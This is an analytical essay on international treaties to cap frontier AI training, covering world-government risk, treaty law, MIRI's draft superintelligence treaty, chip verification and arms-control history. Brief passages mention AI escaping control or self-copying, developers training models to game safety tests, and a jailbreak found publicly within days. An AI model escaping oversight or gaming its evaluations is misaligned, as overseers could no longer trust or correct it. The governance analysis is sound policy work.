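Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He says these are guesses, but the size of the gap shows that he thinks the danger lies in losing independent countries.

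A tyranny that lasted for ever would count as an existential catastrophe, because it would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. So a world government might remove some existential risk and add some of its own. If we assume, pessimistically, that Ord's one-in-six estimate for this century holds for each of the next ten, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. A world government that prevented a third of that would reduce the risk by about 28 percentage points, slightly more than the 25 it would add on Caplan's figure. If the danger passed after this century, as it might, even a world government that prevented every catastrophe would reduce the risk by only about 17 points, less than it would add.

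Einstein said that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but feared another war more. Bess says that people imagine either a "tyrannical superstate" or today's feeble UN, and that a world government could instead be open, decentralised and accountable, more like Wikipedia than a 1950s bureaucracy. But he gives little reason to expect that such a government would stay that way. Constitutions have failed in many countries, and if a world government's constitution failed, people could not flee abroad or get help from outside.

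Caplan's argument has little force against binding minimum rules, which leave about 200 independent states in place. It has more force against some forms of pooled authority. If only one international project were allowed to build frontier AI, whoever took control of it might gain power over everybody. Minimum rules can still help tyrants at home, as Thierer feared, because a treaty that required monitoring would give a dictator a good excuse for it.

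### Could voters still change their minds?

Trump's complaint about the International Criminal Court was that nobody had elected it. The economist Dani Rodrik developed a more careful version of this worry in *The Globalization Paradox* (2011). He argues that countries can't fully combine deep economic integration, national self-government and democracy, and must settle for two of the three:

- Nations can keep their governments and integrate deeply, but the governments must then follow the rules that global markets demand, whatever voters prefer.
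- People can have deep integration and democracy if they move democracy up to the global level, but nations then lose most of their power.
- Nations can keep both self-government and democracy if they limit how far their economies integrate.

The trilemma arises because deep integration affects so many areas. To remove every obstacle to trade and investment, countries have to align their rules on banking, food, medicines, taxes and labour, which leaves voters little to decide. A cap on AI training would take only one decision away from them. Rodrik draws a similar distinction in *Putting Global Governance in Its Place* (2020). He thinks the case for global rules is strong for global public goods, but that the world economy as a whole is not one of them. Safety from existential risk clearly is a global public good, so his case for global rules applies to it.

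Voters would still lose some control, because a parliament can normally repeal its predecessor's laws but can't rewrite a treaty by itself. If AI comes to do much of the world's work, a limit on AI will also limit medicine, wages and growth, so a treaty that looked technical when diplomats signed it could become the main issue at an election.

But voters in most countries have no control over frontier AI now. Without global rules, its effects "risk being imposed on most people" who have no say, according to a UN press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*. Australians had no vote on whether an American company should test the agent that entered their Medicare portal. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, points out that Maas often writes about what "we"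 should do, although a small number of private companies decide what frontier systems to build, how quickly, and when to release them. A treaty that Australia had helped negotiate would give Australians more influence over those decisions. Americans, who can already regulate the companies through Congress, would gain less and give up more.

The democratic objection is much stronger against pooled authority and world federation, because under either one a country can be outvoted and still have to obey. In an interview quoted in the One World Trust article, Harari says people have no reason to accept an election result unless they feel that they share a fate with the other voters. The article answers that crises such as climate change are already creating this feeling worldwide. Perhaps they are, but accepting being outvoted by foreigners on a question of national survival takes much more than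 a shared worry.

It is also unclear how a world parliament would count votes. If each person's vote counted equally, China and India would together have about 35% of the votes and the US about 4%. If each state had one vote, the roughly ten thousand people of Tuvalu would count as much as 1.4 billion Indians. Bess proposes weighted voting as a compromise. He also calls it a major challenge to design a system in which dictatorships and democracies can work together, since a dictator would cast his country's votes without consulting anyone.

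### Who would write the rules?

At the 2017 event, a questioner from Ghana asked Harari how he could justify global governance to countries that globalisation had treated badly, when the idea of "global" would surely be Western. Harari replied that history is extremely unfair and that poor countries would suffer most from climate change and automation, so they had even more reason to want action. This is a good reason for Ghana to want rules, but it doesn't answer the questioner's worry about who would write them.

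The best-known evidence for that worry comes from the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which found that seven countries took part in all seven of the prominent AI initiatives it examined, while 118 took part in none. A draft presentation on the UNCTAD website lists the seven countries as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US. It also shows that the other 68 UN members took part in between one and six initiatives.

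The 118 countries were absent from these seven initiatives, mostly clubs of richer countries, but not from every discussion of AI. The sample leaves out UN initiatives, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, and doesn't count a country as taking part merely because it belongs to the European Union or the African Union. World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) omits these limits when it describes the sample as all the significant global initiatives. Still, 61% of the world's states had no part in writing any of the seven.

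The UN has since set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, in which every member can take part. These give more countries a voice but no power to make rules. Chesterman, the principal researcher for the UN report, thinks the strongest argument for including more countries may be practical, because a regime will work only if it covers the places developers could move to.

The board that writes the laws of football has eight votes. The associations of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland hold four, and FIFA casts the other four on behalf of the whole world. Other countries accept this unequal arrangement because a rule like offside doesn't favour any country. An AI rule could easily favour the countries that write it. If the leading countries set a cap just above the size of the models they already have, they would keep what they had built, and everyone else would have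 to buy from them for as long as the cap lasted.

This objection applies to minimum rules as much as to a world government, and probably more, since a few powerful states could write such rules quickly among themselves. It is weaker when a rule mainly restrains the states that wrote it. If the US and China agreed to stop training larger models, they would bear most of the burden, and Ghana would get much of the safety without giving anything up. If the agreement also kept useful AI out of Ghana, its government could fairly ask for access or money in return.

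### What if the rule is wrong?

When countries make their own rules, they can learn from one another's mistakes. Chesterman says, for example, that the US fell behind in stem cell research after restricting it in 2001. Americans could see what they were missing because other countries had continued the research. If the whole world had adopted the American policy, nobody would have known what progress it had prevented.

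With existential risks, though, separate experiments can be disastrous, for the same reason as in the unilateralist's curse. If five countries write their own rules on dangerous AI, and each has an independent 20% chance of making them far too lax, there is a 67% chance that at least one does. With a single common rule, the chance would be 20%. If the possible mistake is instead making the rules far too strict, the chance that all five countries make it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so at least one would almost certainly avoid it and the others could copy that country's rules. With a common rule, there is a 20% chance that everyone is stuck with the mistake.

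Common rules are worth having where one lax country could endanger everybody, but they are a bad idea for most other AI questions, such as copyright or the use of chatbots in schools. Maas wants to leave room for experiment. By Chesterman's account, Maas thinks several overlapping institutions can try different approaches and learn from each other. That approach suits most AI policy, but it doesn't help where the first failed experiment can't be undone.

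A mistake in a treaty is also harder to fix than a mistake in a law. Chesterman recalls that under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, read literally, people could be jailed for sharing a password with their spouse. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021. No court has that authority over all states, so the parties to a treaty usually have to agree on any change, and a country that benefits from the mistake can refuse. This is a bigger problem for AI, because a cap on computing power that is sensible one year may be far too loose the next as training gets cheaper.

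States can limit the damage from a mistaken rule by setting review dates, letting a technical body adjust the numbers, or including a right to withdraw, though each of these also makes the rule easier to weaken. A cap that is too strict delays new medicines until the parties raise it, but if a cap is too lax and someone loses control of a superintelligence, nobody may be able to correct the mistake. That is a good reason to start with a strict cap, provided the parties can raise it later. A world government that enforced a mistaken ban for centuries could deprive humanity of most of what AI might have given it, and no country would be free to show that the ban was unnecessary.

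## What would make an AI agreement binding?

States that wanted a legally binding cap on AI training would normally put it in a treaty. A government usually signs the treaty first to show that it intends to join, then gives its final consent by ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament. In the US, two-thirds of the senators present must approve. The treaty usually enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it.

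A treaty can take years to enter into force. A conference adopted the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which contains the main rules about treaties, in May 1969, but it did not take effect until January 1980. The US signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it. That matters less than it might, because the convention mostly wrote down customs that already bound states, according to LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. A new cap on AI training would have no such customs behind it, and a ten-year wait could make it worthless. Negotiators could avoid the wait by letting the treaty take effect as soon as the US and China had ratified it.

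Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty in force "is binding upon the parties to it", and they must carry it out in good faith. Under Article 27, a government cannot use its own country's law to justify breaking a treaty. If an American court struck down a limit on AI training that a treaty required, the US would generally be in breach of that treaty.

Leaving a treaty is harder than people often assume. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows a state to leave only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to. Article 62 allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, had relied on the old circumstances when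 they consented, and would now face radically different obligations. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But negotiators would almost certainly have discussed that possibility, so a state could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen it.

### Binding on paper

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes agreements by three features. Obligation is how far an agreement legally binds states. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority it gives to third parties, such as a court or an agency, to apply the rules and settle disputes. An agreement can be strong in one and weak in the others.

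| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of these features so that researchers could ask whether more legalized agreements work better. A treaty can be fully binding and require very little. The 1985 ozone convention bound its members mostly to general aims, and states added exact rules only two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. A treaty can also have a perfect compliance record because it forbids only things that nobody wanted to do.

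*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) points out that governments often prefer softer agreements. A government unsure how AI will develop might accept a vague duty, or a precise rule it can legally ignore, but refuse a rule that is both precise and binding. But vagueness is dangerous between rivals. If a treaty only required them to develop AI "responsibly", each could excuse its own projects and accuse the other of cheating.

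### When would a state keep its word?

Suppose a state could gain G by secretly breaking an agreement. The others have a probability p of catching it, and would then impose a loss of L. If the state cares only about these payoffs, it complies when

p × L > G

If a state would gain 10 by cheating and lose 40 if caught, the chance of detection must exceed 25% to deter it. The loss can include sanctions, a damaged reputation, or the other side's decision to start cheating too. If the other parties punish only half of the breaches they detect, the average loss per detected breach falls to 20 and the chance of detection must exceed 50%. If they punish every breach they detect and also take away the gain, a chance above 20% is enough, because a state that is caught loses 40 and keeps none of the 10.

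All of this assumes that other states can still punish a breach when they discover it. A state that secretly built a superintelligence and kept control of it might by then be too powerful to punish. In that case, even a harsh treaty penalty has no deterrent value unless the others can find the project and stop it before it succeeds. Let s be the probability that they do. If success is worth 100 to the state and failure is worth −40, the state complies only when 40s > 100(1 − s), so s must exceed 71%. If success is worth 1,000, s must exceed 96%.

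The treaty mainly has to deter governments that are too optimistic about controlling AI, since those that expect to lose control have nothing to gain by cheating. The parties can do this by making cheating slower or their own response faster. "Breakout time" is arms controllers' term for how long a cheat needs to carry out the project from start to finish.

The parties could also build the response to a violation into the hardware. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the US and China permanently shut down each other's data centres, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Finke assumes no such hardware exists, in which case the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The damage to a country's reputation might outweigh a gain of 10 from breaking the agreement, but is unlikely to outweigh a gain of 1,000.

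### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and his colleagues at MIRI published a full draft treaty in November 2025. Its first article forbids states to develop superintelligence or let anyone else do so on their territory. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft sets limits on things inspectors can measure. It presumes that anyone who exceeds those limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

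The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model:

- Up to 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report its code and data in advance, use only methods from an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Training with more than 10²⁴ operations is illegal, apart from exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.
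- Further training of a model that existed before the treaty must not exceed 10²³.

The cap of 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) operations is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as many to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap. People could keep using those models, since nobody can recall open-weight models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training. They chose a cautious number because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be.

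The next articles would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be at a declared site within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Governments would update their lists every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. If inspectors couldn't verify what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

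The treaty would have to cover Taiwan's chip factories, but China would not accept Taiwan as a party to a treaty between states. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear policy. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the US.

#### Why limit research as well?

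A cap on computing power would not stop progress by itself, as Finke points out, because developers also improve their data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take only 10²² in about 4.2 years. The draft lets anyone perform that many operations without permission, and 16 H100s can do so in about a week.

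The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training over many small sites. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Governments would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, and American and Chinese officials could interview them. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, so officials could plausibly keep track of many of the people who matter most.

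The restrictions on research are probably the hardest part of the draft to accept. Scher and colleagues themselves call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". The draft allows research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, but a better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a general one. An official would have to decide whether a method counted as medical or general before anyone published it. The draft's closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. Even with the restrictions in place, a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without anyone noticing.

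#### What the critics say

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear policy and collects the usual objections to the comparison. Like Thierer, critics argue that AI has many harmless uses and is hard to detect. They add that private companies develop it, experts disagree about its risks, and it changes quickly. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show which nuclear policies won't work for AI.

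Chips partly answer the objection about detection, since they are physical objects that few factories can make. The objection about AI's many uses is more serious. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can keep its nuclear power stations, but a country that accepts the MIRI draft also gives up the peaceful uses of future general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues accept this loss. They also concede that the treaty would end the US lead, could leak secrets, and would create some tools that an authoritarian government could misuse. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave between one and ten people in charge of it. This is a good answer for people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who don't would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

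### Could inspectors find the chips?

To verify compliance, states would declare their data centres, and inspectors would visit them. Inspectors would also compare the number of chips factories had sold with the number owners had declared. States would watch one another with satellites and other intelligence tools, which arms treaties call "national technical means".

Inspection is the closest of these to being ready for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest form of auditing, which aims to catch a developer who is deceiving the auditors, is not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspection as established but invasive, and inspection by video link as relatively established. Another method,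 which it classes as novel, is to tell a buyer at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, to check that the buyer still has them. The US could try such methods on exported chips now and learn which ones would work in a treaty.

Chips that report on their own use are further off. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips secure enough to resist tampering by a capable government that feared getting caught. They had seen no significant progress since. Until such chips exist, inspectors would have to rely on cameras, power meters and rerunning computations that the owner had declared. They could also connect the chips with slow cables to hinder training, which needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does.

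Inspectors can't do any of this at a site they don't know about. Scher and colleagues estimate how useful each method would be against hidden clusters of different sizes, and how long such a cluster would take to reach the cap.

| Power of the hidden cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Methods that would be very useful to foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Satellites, electricity monitoring, inspections, sales records, whistleblowers |
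| 1,000 | 12 days | Inspections, sales records, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | Inspections, sales records, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | Sales records, whistleblowers |

The mid-sized clusters in the table are the most worrying, because the largest are easy to see and the smallest are slow. A thousand H100s draw about 700 kilowatts, which could pass for the power use of an ordinary industrial site. Satellites are only somewhat useful for finding clusters of that size, and an inspection helps only once somebody suspects a site. Sales records also miss smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. One per cent of the lower figure would be enough for a cluster of 1,000.

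The draft's procedure for handling suspected violations is fast by diplomatic standards. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation isn't good enough, inspectors can demand access to the site within 24 hours. If the parties took these steps in order, inspectors would arrive about six days after the complaint. By then a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could have finished five training runs at the cap, and a cluster of 1,000 would be halfway through its first.

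A run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model weaker than many already in use. A run a hundred times larger would take 10,000 chips about four months, so a low cap gives the other parties time to act before a party that cheats can train a dangerous model. This is a better reason for a low cap than any danger from the smaller model. But the time shrinks as algorithms improve, so the treaty's verification depends on its research limits.

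Tracking methods that are technically ready may still face legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies the methods for tracking AI chips, deliberately leaves out these problems, as well as consumer chips. An army may refuse to let foreigners into its data centres even if the cameras work perfectly. Scher and colleagues would use more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at such sites, but other members might see that as a privilege for the strongest members.

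### What would happen to violators and outsiders?

The draft gives the daily work to a technical body with its own inspectors, whose director can tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency. The draft looks strong on obligation, precision and delegation, the measures used in *The Concept of Legalization*. But an Executive Council, which at first includes only the US and China and decides by consensus, can veto anything the technical body does.

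Requiring consensus is a serious weakness. The Council must approve every surprise inspection, so the US could block an inspection of an American site and China could block one of a Chinese site. Either country could also stop the Council from finding it in violation of the treaty, because the draft doesn't bar members from voting on their own cases. Even without a veto, inspectors could make at most 20 surprise visits a year to any one country.

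Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, and the US and China would each use their own intelligence services to check on the other. Each would also receive everything the technical body learned. So the treaty would help them watch each other, but they would still have to enforce it against each other.

For serious cases the draft authorises "Protective Actions". If there is credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence, any member may sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centre. Members should normally try sanctions first. The attacker must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not annex territory. The other members promise not to retaliate for a measured response. These rules are meant to make the threat of sabotage discussed in *Superintelligence Strategy* more predictable. They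 would work best against a small country, because a nuclear power that had just lost its main data centres might retaliate despite its promise.

The draft applies Protective Actions to countries that never joined, and its legal basis is shaky. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty can't impose obligations on a state without its consent. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers dispute how far it allows a state to strike first. Few would call a training run an armed attack. If leaders believed that the run might kill everyone, the legal doubt probably wouldn't stop them, but a government that was merely worried about a competitor could also claim self-defence.

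Under the MIRI draft treaty, countries that didn't join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, while members could buy chips and use them under supervision. Critics cited by Hatz say such members-only clubs deepen the divide between countries that have a technology and countries that don't. The draft would also divide the members, because the US and China could amend the treaty without the others, who could only make suggestions.

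### How would the limits end?

To see how a cap on AI training might end, Finke looked at earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None includes conditions that would void the whole agreement. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

Finke considers several conditions for relaxing a cap on AI training. Those that reflect the danger most accurately tend to be the hardest to check. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it may arrive before AI is safe, and developers would spend the waiting time preparing to race again. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence, because the most dangerous systems would not exist yet, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. A panel of experts could judge the risk better, but governments might resent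 leaving the decision to them.

So Finke would leave the choice until later. The cap would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to work out when it would be safe to relax it. If the members couldn't agree on conditions by then, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. About seven out of ten of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required longer notice. Finke chose the shorter period so that members could respond if an outsider began building a large data centre.

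The MIRI draft has no end date. A state may leave after 12 months' notice, but must first hand over or disable all its monitored chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. Finke's exit terms are easier and riskier, since a member could keep its data centres, wait four months, and then lawfully do everything the treaty had banned.

The two designs also differ in what happens when members disagree. Finke imagines 33 countries signing, China and the 32 members of NATO. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that the danger is over. If an extension needed everyone's agreement, the chance that at least one country would block it by mistake would be 1 − 0.95³³, or about 82%. Under the MIRI draft, the limits would end by mistake only if the US and China both made this error, a 0.25% chance. But either of them could keep the limits in place long after everyone else thought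 AI was safe. Finke allows for a version in which the consent of some members would be enough for an extension, and his plan probably needs it.

### A lighter agreement

States could also let frontier development continue under common safety standards. Hatz describes one such plan, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), in which each member would regulate its own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and help keep chips from countries that stayed out. Members could agree on tests of whether a model can do dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon or copy itself without permission. Developers would have to run these tests before releasing a model and fix any problems they found. Finke notes that some AI companies already have policies of this kind.

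This would be much less burdensome. Companies could keep improving their models, governments wouldn't have to police research, and inspectors could concentrate on a few developers. The rules could still be legally binding and precise. A government that thinks catastrophe unlikely might well accept them, and they would probably reduce the harm from people misusing models.

Tests would do less about loss of control. A test can only examine a model that already exists, and by then it may have escaped or someone may have stolen it. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires more intrusive monitoring. Tests also miss weaknesses. Finke describes a test of how well a model resisted attempts to make it produce harmful answers. In about 3,000 hours of testing, nobody found a method that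 worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days.

Even a good test would not be enough by itself if failures were irreversible. If the test caught nine out of ten dangerous models, and developers eventually built ten, the chance of catching all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A developer under pressure might also train a model to pass the test without making it safe.

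States could begin with the lighter agreement and tighten it, as they did with the ozone layer. Scher and colleagues sketch a path from a joint declaration to secure hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, and only later to the cap. But Finke warns that AI moves much faster than ozone depletion did. To avoid negotiating the cap during a crisis, the parties could write it into the first treaty and agree which test result would bring it into force. They would also need to count their chips and train their inspectors before the cap took effect.

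## What do agreements on weapons show?

A state that accepted a cap on AI training would give up a possible advantage over its rivals. Governments have faced this choice before with warships, missiles, germs and poison gas, and they have usually chosen to arm. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the cost of the world's armed forces at $2.7 trillion in 2016, about 2.2% of world output. If two rivals both cut their forces in proportion, each could save money without becoming weaker against the other, yet they rarely do this.

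Coe and Vaynman think the fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why arms agreements are rare, because a state could remove the other side's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. They argue that states refuse such inspections because inspectors would also see things that could help an enemy in a war.

### When inspectors are dangerous

In their model, one state could arm and another watches it. The watcher must be likely enough to catch cheating, but it must not learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the state that could arm will keep the deal if

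[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λD − k

where

- λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within a given period;
- τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded;
- S is the largest reward the watcher can offer for keeping the deal, which the state loses if the watcher detects the effort or the weapon appears;
- D is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if the deal had simply collapsed;
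- k is the cost of the effort.

Suppose, for illustration, that S = 20, D = 100 and k = 2. The watcher then needs at least a 33% chance of detecting an effort in progress if λ is 10%, and about an 88% chance if λ is 20%. So weapons that a state can build quickly need much closer watching.

Now suppose that spies and satellites alone give a 20% chance of detection. At that level, keeping the deal is worth 50 to the watcher and attacking is worth 30. Inspections can raise the chance of detection, but they also reveal information that makes an attack worth 5 more for each extra ten percentage points. The watcher will keep the deal as long as detection stays below 60%. For the slower weapon, any level between 33% and 60% suits both sides. For the faster one, no level does, so the two states make no deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

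Iraq shows how badly weapons inspections can end. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had to establish whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, though it meant to restart them once sanctions ended. Yet Iraqi officials kept obstructing the inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. The inspectors had good reason to look there, since the palaces were big enough to hide weapons work and the security office was responsible for concealing it. But the US was also backing plots to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the US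 invaded in 2003.

### Warships

In 1922 the US, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It fixed the total tonnage of their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, so Japan could have 315,000 tons while the US and Britain had 525,000 each. A new battleship could weigh at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 16 inches.

The treaty didn't provide for inspections because governments didn't need them. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers reported on the work. The British Admiralty called inspection "clearly unnecessary". A navy could probably hide a few extra tons on each ship, but not enough to matter.

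The great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army in weeks, so only close inspection would have detected cheating. Such inspection was possible, since the Allies had used it to supervise Germany's disarmament after the First World War. Even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that it had worked.

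Britain would not accept inspection at home, partly because it wanted to hide its weakness from France, whose security against a German attack it had guaranteed. The First Lord of the Admiralty feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". The US did not want Japan to learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. Warships could be limited without inspectors, but the other forces could not, as Coe and Vaynman's account would predict.

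The Washington treaty's limits restrained battleship building for over a decade. Navies spent some of the money they saved on cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, until another treaty covered them in 1930. Finke notes that several parties broke the Washington agreement, some only in spirit and some outright, but he counts it as a relative success. Many Japanese officers thought the ratio humiliating. As they gained influence, Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later. Good information about Japanese shipyards had made the treaty possible, but it gave Japan no reason to stay once its government wanted a bigger navy.

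### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the US was the only country with nuclear weapons. On 14 June that year the financier Bernard Baruch presented the UN with an American plan for giving them up. The plan drew on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which a State Department committee had published in March.

An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear operations, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. The committee had concluded that inspectors could never reliably police nations that ran such plants, because a plant making fuel for power stations could also make material for bombs. If the authority alone could run these plants, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what it was for.

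Coe and Vaynman mention that if the powers had banned all motor vehicles in the 1920s, they could have checked limits on mechanised armies without inspectors, but they would have lost their cars and lorries. The low cap in MIRI's draft AI treaty similarly makes violations easier to recognise by forbidding a lot of harmless work as well.

Baruch added that any state caught cheating should face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The US would not stop making bombs or dispose of those it had until the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first sign a ban on nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

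The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research while the US still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the US to give up its bombs in exchange for a promise. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

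Historians disagree about whether the plan could have succeeded. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government was willing to take the risks the other required. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose study Hatz reviews, blame growing hostility between the superpowers, concern for sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Another work in the review concludes that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

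Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so softer wording on the veto would probably not have been enough to win Soviet agreement. A better offer might have included an earlier date for destroying the American bombs, but it is hard to imagine the US Senate accepting that.

Inspection was dangerous for both sides. A 1951 CIA report warned that the more thorough inspections were, the less the Soviet Union could hide and the more the US would have to disclose. The plan's target of no bombs at all was also unusually difficult. If two countries have a hundred bombs each, ten hidden ones change little, but if both are supposed to have none, ten could decide a war. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, D is much larger, so inspectors have to be much more thorough. But even if inspectors had revealed nothing to anyone, the two sides would still have quarrelled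 over who should disarm first.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments later settled for a more limited agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons (the US, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep them for the time being. The other members promised never to acquire any, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

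The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks whether countries are keeping their promise not to build nuclear bombs. Each member declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they find. They weigh and sample the material, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They aim to notice in time if about 8 kg of plutonium goes missing, roughly the amount a first bomb might need.

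Inspections were poor at detecting nuclear material that a state had not declared. After the 1991 war, inspectors found that Iraq, a member in good standing, had run a large secret nuclear programme, partly at sites close to those they had been visiting. In 1997 the IAEA therefore introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it.

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

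It is hard to tell how much of this the treaty achieved, because many countries never wanted a bomb and American allies could rely on American protection. A work that Hatz reviews argues that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. That is a discouraging precedent for AI, since it suggests that the two leading countries might agree only after both had built something very dangerous.

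The inspections fit Coe and Vaynman's account well. Reactors and enrichment plants are few, large and often civilian, so inspecting them reveals little about the host's army. To check that nobody was turning the material into a bomb, inspectors would have to visit military bases, where such work can pass for ordinary explosives testing. Under the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, inspectors likewise monitored enrichment plants closely, but not the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. The US abandoned that agreement in 2018.

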